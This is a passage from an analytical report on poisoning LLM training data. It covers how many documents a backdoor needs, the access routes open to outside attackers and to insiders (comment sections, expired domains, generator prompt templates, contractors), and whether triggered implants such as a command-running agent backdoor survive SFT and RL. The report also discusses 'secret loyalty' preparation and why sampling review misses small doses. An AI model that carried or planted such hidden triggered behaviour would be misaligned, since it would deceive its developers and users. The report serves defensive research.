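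The behaviors were also simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the target behavior was producing gibberish rather than stealing data, so the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something complex. Anthropic is also unsure whether the result extends to backdoors in code or bypassing safety training, which earlier researchers found harder to achieve.

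Results for a more harmful behavior justify the doubt. Hu and colleagues also tested their command-running backdoor at doses much smaller than the 0.1% described earlier. With 250 documents, the attack success rate after post-training was 0.0% in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, it was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% respectively, again counted over 32 tries.

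This doesn't refute the constant dose. Hu and colleagues measured success after post-training, which Souly and colleagues did not do in their main experiments. Hu and colleagues also trained only one model for each of these settings, and chance affects the results a lot. At the 0.1% dose, three otherwise identical models with 1.7 billion weights had success rates between 0.3% and 9.4%. The documents Hu and colleagues used were also shorter. The published rates imply about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained around 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the amount in the gibberish experiments. But 2,500 of these documents, with about 500,000 tokens, produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts in the largest model.

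The content of poisoned documents can matter more than their number. With the same 0.1% dose and file-path trigger, writing the documents differently cut the attack's success rate on the largest model from 92.7% to 3.2%.

Graf and colleagues' training runs allow a rough check of whether the constant dose holds for a different behavior. They trained small models on text that favored one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model preferred the favored one. They set the poison as a share of the data, so the number of poisoned tokens is that share times the size of the dataset. The table pairs models that received similar numbers of poisoned tokens and shows the shift in each model's preference, in percentage points, relative to a clean model of the same size.

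| Model | All training tokens | Lower dose (tokens) | Shift | Higher dose (tokens) | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | 2.6 billion | 260,000 | 9.5 | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million weights | 28 billion | 284,000 | 11.1 | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
| 150 million weights | 6 billion | 600,000 | 16.0 | 6 million | 20.1 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 52 billion | 520,000 | 11.2 | 5.2 million | 18.7 |

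In three of the four comparisons, the shifts differ by less than two points, although the larger model saw about ten times as much clean text. This supports the view that the absolute amount of poison matters most. However, the models were tiny, the behavior had no trigger, and later fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models.

Corpus size alone is therefore unlikely to protect a frontier model, but 250 documents is a poor estimate of how many it would take to instill a harmful behavior that survives post-training. About 500,000 short documents worked well for Hu and colleagues. For a corpus like Olmo 3's, the equivalent would still be 500,000 if the effect depends on the number of documents, but about 30 million if it depends on their share of the corpus. An automated campaign might manage 500,000, but 30 million would be much harder to hide.

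### How far outsiders can reach

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that outsiders could alter datasets many developers rely on. Some datasets list web addresses instead of storing the content, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could use this method to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

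Carlini and colleagues also estimated, according to Souly and colleagues, that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. This is almost 1,700 times the share that 250 documents made up in the largest gibberish experiment. Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in the newer corpus behind Olmo 3, but even a few percent of those Wikipedia documents would be tens of thousands of pages.

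The best-known real case is weaker evidence. Banerjee and Aarne write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories. Their only source is a blog post that Pliny co-wrote, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). It reports that R1, without using the internet, dropped its safeguards in response to a prompt that mentioned Pliny's work. Figueroa and Pliny infer that DeepSeek had trained the model on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts for getting around a model's safeguards. They did not examine any of DeepSeek's training data, and they report no comparison with another model or with a similar prompt that didn't mention Pliny.

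Other explanations are at least as plausible. The security company HiddenLayer found R1 vulnerable to jailbreaks in general, so the prompt might have worked without any poisoning. The Stack reported a similar case in which Pliny got around the safeguards of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max through the model's web search tool, which involves no training. Even if R1 did learn a famous set of jailbreaks from the repository, that wouldn't show that someone planted a trigger on purpose. The case shows at most that public text about jailbreaks can end up in training data.

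Graf and colleagues give a more useful estimate of an outsider's chances. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. Multiplying this by the 72% that survive extraction and the 5.5% that pass the filters gives 0.13%, or about one page in 750. To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post far fewer messages.

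The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The researchers posted nothing on live sites, where moderation and spam protection would stop some messages. They also tested only one open set of filters. Their messages averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them would contain far less text than the documents in the gibberish experiments. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. In a separate test, this rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

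An employee who can add text after filtering would need 250 documents, whereas an outsider would need 190,000 attempts, although software can automate those attempts. Anthropic argues that the number of examples was never the main limit on attackers, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. An employee may be able to guarantee inclusion, and can also check that the document arrived. An outsider loses little if a filter deletes their comment, but an employee who edits the filtered corpus gives up the outsider's anonymity and may leave an account name in the logs.

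## Mid-training data: smaller corpora used later in training

For mid-training, a laboratory picks a much smaller set of sources than for pretraining and has AI models write or rewrite much of the text. This gives outsiders fewer ways to tamper with the data and gives more influence to the employees who run the data-generation programs. It is much less clear whether a poisoned document has more effect in mid-training than in pretraining.

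### What goes into the mix

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes that the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of examples moves the weights, falls during mid-training. Laboratories raise the share of code, mathematics and synthetic text. They add long documents either at the same time or in a separate phase.

Ettinger and colleagues drew Olmo 3's 100 billion mid-training tokens from 24 sources and labelled about 57% of the tokens synthetic. The table groups the sources by type.

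| Type | Share of tokens | Documents | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.2% | 35 million | Generated problems and solutions; web pages rewritten by models |
| Code | 20.0% | 28 million | Half filtered public code, half Python rewritten by a model |
| Questions and answers | 13.9% | 128 million | Reddit threads, Wikipedia passages and web text turned into questions by models |
| Worked reasoning | 8.3% | 3 million | Output from several companies' models |
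| Instructions | 6.1% | 16 million | Existing instruction datasets |
| Web pages and academic papers | 32.4% | 25 million | The best pages from the pretraining pool and a separate crawl |

Olmo 3 trains on some of this text twice. Short texts sampled from the mid-training mix make up about two-thirds of the long-document phase, or 33 billion tokens for the smaller model and about 66 billion for the larger one. A mid-training document therefore has roughly a one in three chance of being repeated in the smaller model's training and a two in three chance in the larger one's.

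Other developers order the stages differently. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Meta used 800 billion tokens to train Llama 3.1 to handle long documents before mid-training, while the Qwen models had their long-document training after mid-training. GLM-4.5 had it after supervised fine-tuning. The amount of training that follows a mid-training document therefore varies by laboratory.

### Who assembles the mix and how they test it

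Ettinger and colleagues describe how they divided the work of mid-training, but not how many people did it. They generated or collected candidate datasets for each skill and tested them separately, while also testing the whole mixture. In such a system, one person or a small group could probably build a dataset, although many more people would see its effect on the scores.

In a standard trial, the team trained a model on 5 billion tokens from the candidate dataset and 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. In 80 trial runs, they tested 25 mathematics sources and kept five. They then included promising datasets in the five rounds of full-size tests and fine-tuned the resulting models to check that the gains carried over to post-training.

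Earlier Olmo models went through a similar process with fewer candidate mixtures. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, compares six. The team trained on each mixture three times, with the documents in a different order each time, then averaged the three sets of weights. The average was always at least as good as the best single run.

These trials give an employee an ordinary reason to add a new dataset and a low-compute way to see how it affects a model. Someone who tests an implant in a trial run also leaves a dataset, a job log and a checkpoint that a colleague could later examine.

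### Reasons to expect more or less leverage

Each document makes up a larger share of a smaller corpus, but this may not matter much if an implant needs a near-constant number of documents. Hu and colleagues poisoned a corpus the same size as Olmo 3's mid-training mix, so the equivalent dose for that mix would be about 500,000 documents, whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters more. For pretraining, the estimates under those two assumptions differed by a factor of 60. The mid-training estimate is still rough because Hu and colleagues started with an untrained model, while Olmo 3 enters mid-training after almost 6 trillion tokens of other text.

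Repetition could increase an insider's leverage. The Olmo team used its mathematics data, Wikipedia text and a set of Stack Exchange questions four times each to fill a 300-billion-token mixture for the previous generation of models. A poisoned document in one of those sources would have appeared four times without anyone having to copy it. Less training also follows mid-training than pretraining, so there is less to weaken an implant.

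The falling learning rate reduces the benefit of placing a document late in training. Suppose the rate declines linearly to zero and each update is proportional to it. The first half of the run then accounts for 75% of the total adjustment and the last tenth for only 1%. A document near the end has little training after it, but it also changes the model little. Averaging runs with different data orders further reduces the benefit, since a document that comes last in one run will usually come earlier in the others.

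A smaller set should be easier to inspect, but 100 billion tokens is still too much for people to read document by document. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 570 years without a break. Reviewing 24 sources and the programs behind them is much more realistic. Software that checks every document would also have about 59 times less text to process than in pretraining.

The trial runs are good at catching a dataset that changes the model's ordinary behavior. In one trial, Ettinger and colleagues left markers for chat turns in their instruction data. The models printed the markers in their answers, and their score on school math problems fell from 49 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. The team then removed the markers. An implant that stays inactive without its trigger would not cause such a drop, and Hu and colleagues' backdoor made almost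 no difference to benchmark scores.

Benchmark comparisons can even favor training data that contains the benchmark questions. Before the fifth round, the Olmo team built a tool to find such questions in the training data, and it found complete test or validation sets. Much of this material came from existing public datasets. The team had compared earlier mixtures without filtering it out, and some scores dropped substantially once they did. The tool searches for known questions, so it would not find an unknown trigger.

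### What experiments show about timing

No published experiment seems to have planted a trigger only in mid-training data and then tested for it after post-training. The effect of mid-training on the dose is therefore unknown, and the closest studies differ from such an experiment in important ways.

The closest comparison of timing is for general behavior that needs no trigger. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of mid-training data. They added synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved either well or badly, then gave the models thousands of scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful option. The base model trained without these documents chose the harmful option 45% of the time on the main set of questions.

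Some models had the synthetic documents mixed in throughout training, at about 1% of the data. Others had them only during mid-training, at the same share, or in an extra billion tokens at the very end, half of which were synthetic. Each of the two late versions used 500 million synthetic tokens, or about 680,000 documents of average length. That is an eleventh of the amount in the full-length version.

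Inserting the data later changed the base models more, toward both good and harmful behavior. After post-training, the effect of timing on good behavior was less clear. Models chose the harmful option 13.2% of the time if they had seen the good examples throughout training and 15.2% if they had seen them only at the end. The late examples achieved nearly the same result with much less data.

The documents about bad behavior are more relevant to an attack. When they were spread throughout training, the rate of harmful choices rose only from 45% to 51%, and post-training reversed the difference. Tice and colleagues report that some later insertions produced an increase that lasted through post-training. This is some of the better evidence that timing matters, but each condition had only one training run. The version that inserted the documents at the very end also changed their concentration,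 so it can't show whether timing or concentration was responsible.

Souly and colleagues test more cleanly how timing affects a trigger. Besides the constant-learning-rate runs described earlier, they poisoned the same three checkpoints, each at the learning rate its original schedule prescribed. The model again needed roughly the same number of batches to learn the language-switching backdoor at every checkpoint, although results were noisier at the earliest one, where the learning rate was higher.

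However, neither set of runs reproduced mid-training, because the clean data came from the same corpus throughout and every poisoned batch contained only poisoned data. The results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of a few hundred poisoned documents scattered through a new data mixture while the learning rate falls to zero.

A simple trigger can work without being placed late in training. *Gaperon* (2025), which trained French-English models, deliberately scattered 25,600 harmless examples of switching from English to French through pretraining, each appearing once. After training on trillions of tokens, models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion weights switched language on 91.2%, 98.9% and 99.3% of triggered texts. The number of examples was about a hundred times the 250 documents used in the gibberish experiments, so the result doesn't show how few would have been enough.

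Evidence on memorization is mixed. Ettinger and colleagues searched for benchmark questions mainly in mid-training data because earlier research had found that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. But in *Gaperon*, a model with 8 billion weights spent its last training phase on mixtures containing benchmark test questions and still did not learn all the answers. The questions had to make up 16% of the mixture before the model's average score matched that of Qwen-2-7B, a comparable model. The developers think the rest of the data limited memorization. They didn't test the same questions early in training, so the result doesn't show that late data is less effective than early data.

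Clean data counteracts an attack more when the attacker wants to replace something the model already knows. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on true and false versions of simple facts. The models preferred the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases when 10% of the statements were false, in 27% to 33% when half were false, and in over 55% when at least 90% were false. When all the statements were false, the change became visible after about 100,000 tokens.

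These figures can't be used directly to estimate how much poisoned data a trigger would need. The training data contained only the selected facts, whereas a real mixture contains billions of unrelated tokens. A rare trigger also has almost no clean examples to counteract it, while a false claim about a well-known fact may have thousands. Churina and colleagues' results are therefore more informative about planted misinformation than about backdoors.

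Other research on timing measures different outcomes. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the relationship between the share of corrupted data and the loss of general quality changes during training. They did not measure backdoors. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies when safety data enters a 600-billion-token run, but a model that gets safety data earlier also sees more of it, so the effect of timing is hard to isolate.

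A direct test would need little compute. *KletterMix* (2026), a study of German training data, ran five versions of a short mid-training phase from the same Olmo 3 checkpoint. Each version used 12 billion tokens on one machine with eight GPUs, and the learning rate fell to zero. The same setup could compare the effects of placing a harmless trigger early, late or at random in the data, with identical post-training after each run.

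### Documents that state a rule

Training data can implant a behavior without containing examples of it. In synthetic document fine-tuning, which Wang and colleagues described in 2025, a model generates many documents that treat a claim as true, and another model trains on them. The second model tends to act as though the claim were true, even in situations the documents don't cover.

Hu and colleagues adapted this idea for their backdoor. Their most effective documents stated the link between the trigger and the command in ordinary technical prose. Documents that showed the behavior in sample conversations usually worked less well, even though they looked more like the agent's eventual task. The researchers suggest that clean post-training taught the agent how to use its tools without correcting what it had learned about when to run the command.

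This matters for mid-training because much of the data is already generated prose. A filter that looks for suspicious conversations or commands from an AI assistant could miss a document that only describes a rule. But Hu and colleagues placed their documents in pretraining and followed it directly with supervised fine-tuning, so they did not test whether the same documents would work better in mid-training or whether clean mid-training would weaken the backdoor.

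The effects can also be narrower than the word "belief" suggests. In Tice and colleagues' study, documents about well-behaved AI systems, spread throughout training, cut harmful choices from 40% to 6% on questions the documents were not written to cover. Documents about badly behaved systems had no effect on those questions. A laboratory can't assume that a planted rule will generalize widely or that it will apply only to the situations in the documents.

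### Generator scripts as an access point

A program that generates training data usually inserts a source text into a prompt template, sends the prompt to a model and filters the response. Someone who can change the template, the source texts, the model or the filter can affect far more documents than they could write or edit by hand.

One program in the Olmo 3 pipeline used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. It supplied 101 million of the 236 million documents in the mid-training mix, but only 5.9% of the tokens. Another pipeline rewrote Python code in two steps, one for style and one for efficiency, and contributed 11.7 million documents. A change to the prompt for either step could have affected all of those documents.

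A change to every document should be easy to spot because any sample would contain it, but a change to only some documents is harder to find. If 250 of the 101 million Reddit documents carried a trigger, a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have about a 0.25% chance of seeing one. If 500,000 did, the chance would be over 99%, but the reviewer would still have to recognize that something was wrong. Sampling is therefore better at finding the large doses needed so far to produce harmful behaviors than the small dose that produced gibberish.

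The model that generates the training data could also be compromised. Ettinger and colleagues used several models from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family, so employees of those companies indirectly influenced the data. A laboratory that uses its own models avoids this dependence, but an implant in one of them could then affect the next generation of models. Reading the generated data might not reveal the implant, since such data can sometimes pass on traits that a reader would not notice.

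Existing filters often don't check for unwanted text. For one reasoning dataset, the Olmo team used programs to confirm that the answers were correct. This removes wrong answers, but the reasoning before a correct answer can still contain unwanted text.

Templates are short enough for a colleague to read in full, unlike the output. That review only helps if the approved template produced the dataset. A laboratory can check this by rerunning the recorded program on a sample of the source texts and comparing the results with the stored documents. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the laboratory would have to look for systematic differences unless it had also saved the model version and random settings. The comparison could still miss a change that affected only a few hundred documents.

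## Whether an early implant survives later training

Documents planted in pretraining or mid-training are useful to an attacker only if their effect lasts until the model's release. Each later stage adjusts the weights again and may erase an implant even if nobody running that stage knows it is there.

### How much training follows each entry point

The table compares two pipelines with published details, the one Hu and colleagues used to train their largest model as an agent and the one used to train the larger Olmo 3 model. An update is one adjustment of the weights. The update counts for the agent are estimates from its dataset and batch sizes.

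| Where the implant enters | Later training, 4-billion-weight agent | Later training, Olmo 3 (32 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | About 11,700 updates in 17 hours | About 12 days, from mid-training to RL |
| Mid-training data | No such stage | About 10 days |
| SFT data | About 470 updates in 9.5 hours | Preference training and RL, which took up part of the nine days of post-training |
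| Preference data | About 250 updates in 9 hours | RL only |
| RL tasks or scoring | None | None before the first release, then 21 days of further RL for the next version |
| Final checkpoint | None | None |

The first row leaves out pretraining because poisoned documents at random positions keep appearing until the run ends. At Hu and colleagues' main dose, each batch contained about four poisoned documents. With only 250 documents, one would appear about every 490 updates. If an employee could add documents only in the first days of a run, a much longer stretch of clean training would follow.

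Counting updates can be misleading, because some stages change the weights far more than others. In the agent's pipeline, preference training had about 220 updates, at a learning rate that peaked at one-fortieth of the SFT rate. If update size is proportional to learning rate, preference training adjusted the weights about 0.05% as much as SFT did, and RL about 2% as much. By this estimate, SFT was by far the hardest of the three stages for an implant to survive.

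Late implants lose some of their advantage when a laboratory builds its next model. Starting from random weights discards anything hidden in the old ones, including a swapped checkpoint, but the laboratory may reuse much of the old pretraining corpus. Poisoned documents in that corpus could then affect the new model. So could a poisoned fine-tuning dataset, if the laboratory reuses it.

### A pretraining implant followed to the end

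Hu and colleagues tested their command-running backdoor in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and repeated the runs at the 0.1% dose with three random seeds. In the clean post-training, SFT used about 144,000 examples, almost half of them terminal tasks. Preference training used 9,369 pairs about safety, and RL rewarded correct answers to 200 shell tasks.

The table shows results for the more effective way of writing the documents, at the 0.1% dose. The first figure in each cell is the success rate over 32 attempts, and the figure in brackets is the share of single attempts that produced the command.

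| Trigger | Weights | After SFT | After preference training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 0.6 billion | 14.2% (0.7%) | 15.4% (0.8%) | 13.1% (0.7%) |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7 billion | 55.9% (14.1%) | 56.0% (13.6%) | 51.9% (10.9%) |
| Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 92.0% (48.7%) | 91.3% (48.3%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 3.1% (0.2%) | 3.9% (0.3%) | 2.1% (0.1%) |
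| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 6.8% (0.8%) | 6.9% (0.8%) | 4.0% (0.4%) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 13.1% (2.2%) | 13.8% (2.3%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command raises every figure, but by less than it would if all prompts were alike. At 50.9% per attempt, 32 independent attempts would almost always include a success. Yet about 7% of prompts never produced the command, so some prompts must be much less susceptible than others. This variation is clearer for the rare string, whose 1.8% rate would give at least one success on about 44% of prompts if it were uniform. The actual share was 10.5%, and on those prompts the command appeared in roughly one attempt in six.

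The single-attempt figure is the better guide for an agent that encounters the file path once. Such an agent runs the attacker's command about half the time. With the rare string, it would do so about once in 55 encounters. That rate would still be useful to an attacker who can plant the string in many places or try again after a failure.

The poison almost certainly caused the models to produce the command, since control models trained without it never did, even when the trigger was present. The file-path trigger also generalized to paths that were not in the poisoned documents. After SFT, the largest model's 32-attempt rate was 92.0% on those paths and 92.2% on paths that were in the documents.

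The implant sometimes had almost no visible effect before post-training. With the file path, the 32-attempt rate for the three largest base models ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. After SFT, it was at least 83.8% for all three. Hu and colleagues attribute the low early rates to the base models not yet knowing the chat format used in the tests. A laboratory could therefore test a base model with the correct trigger, find almost nothing, and still release a badly compromised agent.

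This also means that 92% is not a retention rate. SFT taught the model the format in which the command could appear and may have weakened the implant at the same time, and the experiment measures the combined effect. Only the changes during preference training and RL show how a working implant responds to more training, and those two stages were short.

RL weakened the rare-string implant. The average 32-attempt rate fell by between a quarter and a half at all three model sizes. In a separate run, a model with 1.7 billion weights was trained on a smaller corpus containing 50,000 poisoned documents, and its rate fell from 29.4% to 20.8% during RL. Some of this decline could be due to chance, since three models with 1.7 billion weights and the file-path trigger that differed only in their random seeds finished at rates between 24.4% and 83.5%. It is safer to conclude that a short RL stage did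 not reliably remove the implant than that RL has no effect.

### Earlier results on survival

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison from pretraining survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They trained models with about 0.6 to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied clean SFT and preference training, with no RL stage. They counted an implant as persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, a much weaker standard than requiring it to work on most prompts.

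Three of the four implants tested survived later training. One made the model produce gibberish and worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Another made the model repeat its private instructions. The third had no trigger and biased the model's answers toward certain products or false facts. The gibberish implant still survived with a hundredth of the main amount of poisoned data, or about a million tokens.

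The fourth attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but it failed. Poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones when the trigger was present. They often produced incoherent text, however, so the trigger had some effect. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which were trained on about 5% of the data in a full training run, were too weak to learn the behavior properly.

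*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) had reported more durable implants earlier that year, but these came from fine-tuning. The team taught one of Anthropic's Claude models to insert security flaws into code when it saw a trigger. The implant stayed active through RL that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). In one setup the model inserted slightly more flaws afterward, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or a side effect of better coding. According to Souly and colleagues, the implants lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad, and SFT on safe behavior was the most effective way to remove them.

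Zhang and colleagues question whether an attacker could realistically poison a model after pretraining with so much malicious data. The objection is fair for an outsider but much weaker for an employee who works on fine-tuning, so *Sleeper Agents* may be more relevant to insiders than to the web attackers it was often taken to represent.

### How clean training weakens an implant

Further pretraining on clean text weakens an implant slowly. Souly and colleagues trained an open model until their language-switching backdoor worked almost every time, then continued with clean data for at least 1,700 updates. The success rate fell at a speed that depended on how they had arranged the poisoned examples. One implant weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 updates. They draw no general rule from this because they compared only three arrangements.

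In another run, they added five poisoned batches shortly before the end of pretraining, then finished the original schedule with clean data. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates. Going from 100 to 1,000 updates therefore lowers it about as much as going from 10 to 100, so most of the loss comes early and some of the effect can last a long time. But the clean stretch was only about 1,000 updates out of 143,000, and the pattern might not hold over a longer one.

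Fine-tuning weakened implanted behavior more. When Souly and colleagues placed all the poisoned examples at the start of a fine-tuning run, 100,000 clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Data that directly contradicted the implanted behavior worked best. They trained models with the language-switching backdoor to answer German questions in English, and 2,000 such examples almost eliminated the behavior in the open model, while 100 brought the rate below 30% in GPT-3.5. A laboratory that doesn't know what behavior to look for can't write such examples on purpose, though its ordinary safety data may happen to contradict some implants.

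Zhan and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They studied a developer who unknowingly starts from a compromised model and trains it to fix software bugs. An insider who altered a checkpoint before SFT would create much the same situation. At first, the models uploaded a file of credentials on all 100 triggered test prompts. After 3,000 clean SFT updates, the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights did so on 8%, 20% and 7% of prompts, respectively. After another 150 steps of RL, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

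These rates come from one attempt per prompt, so they should be compared with the bracketed figures in the table above. The attacker in these tests also did nothing to protect the implant. Zhan and colleagues show that a prepared attacker can do considerably better, so a laboratory should not treat 20% as an upper limit. In one variant of the test, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during RL. The increase amounts to six prompts, and the researchers say they have not resolved whether it would recur.

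The largest of these implants would also have been easy to notice because the model's performance fell sharply. The 30-billion-weight model solved 101 of 300 software tasks before the implant and 20 afterward, a drop that any laboratory comparing the two checkpoints on ordinary benchmarks would have wanted to explain. Hu and colleagues' pretraining implant caused no such drop.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that mixing in clean examples of the same kind as the poisoned ones can strengthen the unwanted trait. The clean and poisoned examples were in the same fine-tuning run, so this result doesn't contradict the decline under later clean training. It does mean that adding clean data to a suspicious dataset is no substitute for removing the bad examples.

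### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the later training covers. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, the behavior Zhang and colleagues' failed implant was supposed to undo, but their post-training data contained little that would discourage gibberish after a strange string. The language-switching backdoor also disappeared quickly once the model had practiced the opposite behavior. This explanation fits several results, but no experiment has held the implant fixed and varied only how closely the later data contradicts it.

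It can't be the whole explanation, because both teams that implanted commands in agents also trained those agents on clean tasks of the same general type. The form of the poison probably explains some of the gap. Zhan and colleagues taught the behavior with examples of an agent carrying it out, which worked far less well than stated rules in Hu and colleagues' pretraining data. This remains a guess because the two studies differ in so many other ways.

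Evidence on model size is contradictory. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the implant, as did Hubinger and colleagues, but Zhan and colleagues' middle-sized model kept the most. Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over another, found nearly the reverse. At the highest dose, the poison shifted their base models of every size by about 19 to 21 percentage points. After the same clean SFT, the smallest model, with 65 million weights, retained about 40% of that shift, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights retained less than 15%.

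These trends may conflict less than they seem to. Clean examples can correct a preference without a trigger but seldom involve a rare trigger, and a larger model may learn more from such corrections. But Zhang and colleagues' third implant was also a preference without a trigger, and it produced a consistent bias after post-training in models up to five times larger than any Graf and colleagues tested. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, which may matter more than size. For now, extrapolating either trend to a frontier model is risky.

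### Reinforcement learning at frontier scale

All of these experiments used short RL stages. Hu and colleagues ran about 60 batches on 200 single-step tasks, and Zhan and colleagues trained for 150 steps on 1,600 longer tasks. Olmo 3's RL data contained about 65 times as many prompts as Zhan and colleagues used, and its extended run alone took three weeks. Hu and colleagues' RL also penalized the model for moving too far from its starting point. Such penalties are meant to keep training stable, but they could also help preserve an implant.

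More RL could leave an implant intact or weaken it. During RL, a model learns from the scores of its own answers, so if the trigger never comes up, no score applies to the hidden behavior. The implant then changes only as a side effect of other learning. This may be why *Sleeper Agents* and the agent studies found that implants survived. Thousands of further updates might still erode an implant, and 150 steps are too few to tell.

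If the trigger comes up during later training, the implant could be removed or detected. The ordinary file path used as a trigger in Hu and colleagues' study contained the name of an AI company, and real paths like it are most common on that company's own machines. An agent in training there might encounter one, run the attacker's command, fail its task and receive a low score. If this happened often enough, training would remove the behavior. The command would also try to download and run a program, which could alert whoever monitors the network. The trigger that works best after release may therefore also be the most likely to activate during training, though no published experiment has tested this.

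Laboratories are best placed to test whether an early implant survives, because few others can afford runs of this size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers put harmless backdoors into large training runs at several doses and check which ones remain at the end. Testing the backdoors at intervals during RL would also show whether long training weakens, preserves or strengthens them. It would also help to let one harmless trigger appear in the RL tasks and keep another out.

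### Early data as preparation for a later change

An early implant may not need to survive as a complete behavior. Pretraining documents could supply knowledge that a smaller, later change trains the model to act on. For a secret loyalty, the documents might describe a person, their interests and how a devoted assistant would serve them. A few fine-tuning examples could then refer to that knowledge without spelling it out. Little in ordinary post-training would push the model to lose such background knowledge, so it might last even if a full backdoor would not.

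If this is right, the later dataset could be smaller and look more innocent, and a reviewer who saw only one of the two datasets might find nothing wrong. The datasets could also come from different people, such as an outsider who posts documents on the web and an employee with access only to fine-tuning data. The same preparation might also affect safety monitors, since laboratories sometimes build them from the same base model.

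Planting early documents about a famous politician, company or government may add little, because the model already knows a great deal about them. It should help most when the beneficiary is obscure or the documents contain an invented rule that the model couldn't learn anywhere else. Even then, the attacker needs access to two training stages or an accomplice, and could be caught at either stage.

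Existing experiments support parts of the argument. Hu and colleagues showed that documents seen early in training can teach a base model a rule that it barely acts on until SFT teaches it the right format. But their SFT data contained no poison, so the later stage added only a general skill. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) showed that fine-tuning on a few dozen examples with harmless replies could make models with 1 and 8 billion weights give harmful answers. The models' ability to give those answers came from ordinary training, so the result shows that fine-tuning can activate an existing ability, but not that deliberately planting one beforehand helps.

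Souly and colleagues found that earlier training can change how many poisoned examples a later attack needs. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor at the start of a fine-tuning run but not at the end, after the model had trained on clean examples. Late attacks needed fewer poisoned examples when less clean training came before them. The researchers have no good explanation for this. The earlier data in their experiments made poisoning harder, while the preparation argument depends on earlier data making it easier.

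It is therefore still a conjecture that deliberately planted knowledge would reduce the number of poisoned examples needed later, make those examples harder to detect, or weaken safety monitors. A direct test would start with three groups of otherwise identical base models and a harmless target behavior. One group would train on preparatory documents, another on the same number of unrelated synthetic documents, and the third on neither. Researchers would then fine-tune copies of each model with 0, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 250 poisoned examples, give every copy the same clean training, and compare how many poisoned examples each group needed to reach a given success rate.

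The copies with no poisoned examples are essential because they would show whether the early documents created the behavior by themselves. If the prepared models needed 20 examples and the other two groups needed 100, that would strongly support the argument. If all three groups needed about the same number, preparation would add little for that behavior. Reviewers could also test the claim about detection by trying to find the poisoned examples without being told which ones they were.

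An academic group with a good computing budget could run this test. It would take nine pretraining runs, with three seeds for each experimental group to allow for chance differences between runs. Hu and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion weights in 3.7 days on eight GPUs, and fine-tuning a copy took them less than five hours.

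## Supervised fine-tuning datasets

In published experiments, a few dozen poisoned examples were enough to implant a simple backdoor during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). One employee or contractor could write that many in a day or two. More complex behaviors took hundreds or thousands of examples. The experiments also left out steps that a lab's real datasets go through.

### Where the examples come from

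An SFT example pairs a prompt with the response the model should give. For an agent, it records a whole task, including each command and its result. Training normally corrects the model only on the assistant's part of the example and treats the rest as context.

People write some of the responses in fine-tuning datasets. Souly and colleagues note that laboratories often gather this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have done less work on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison web pages.

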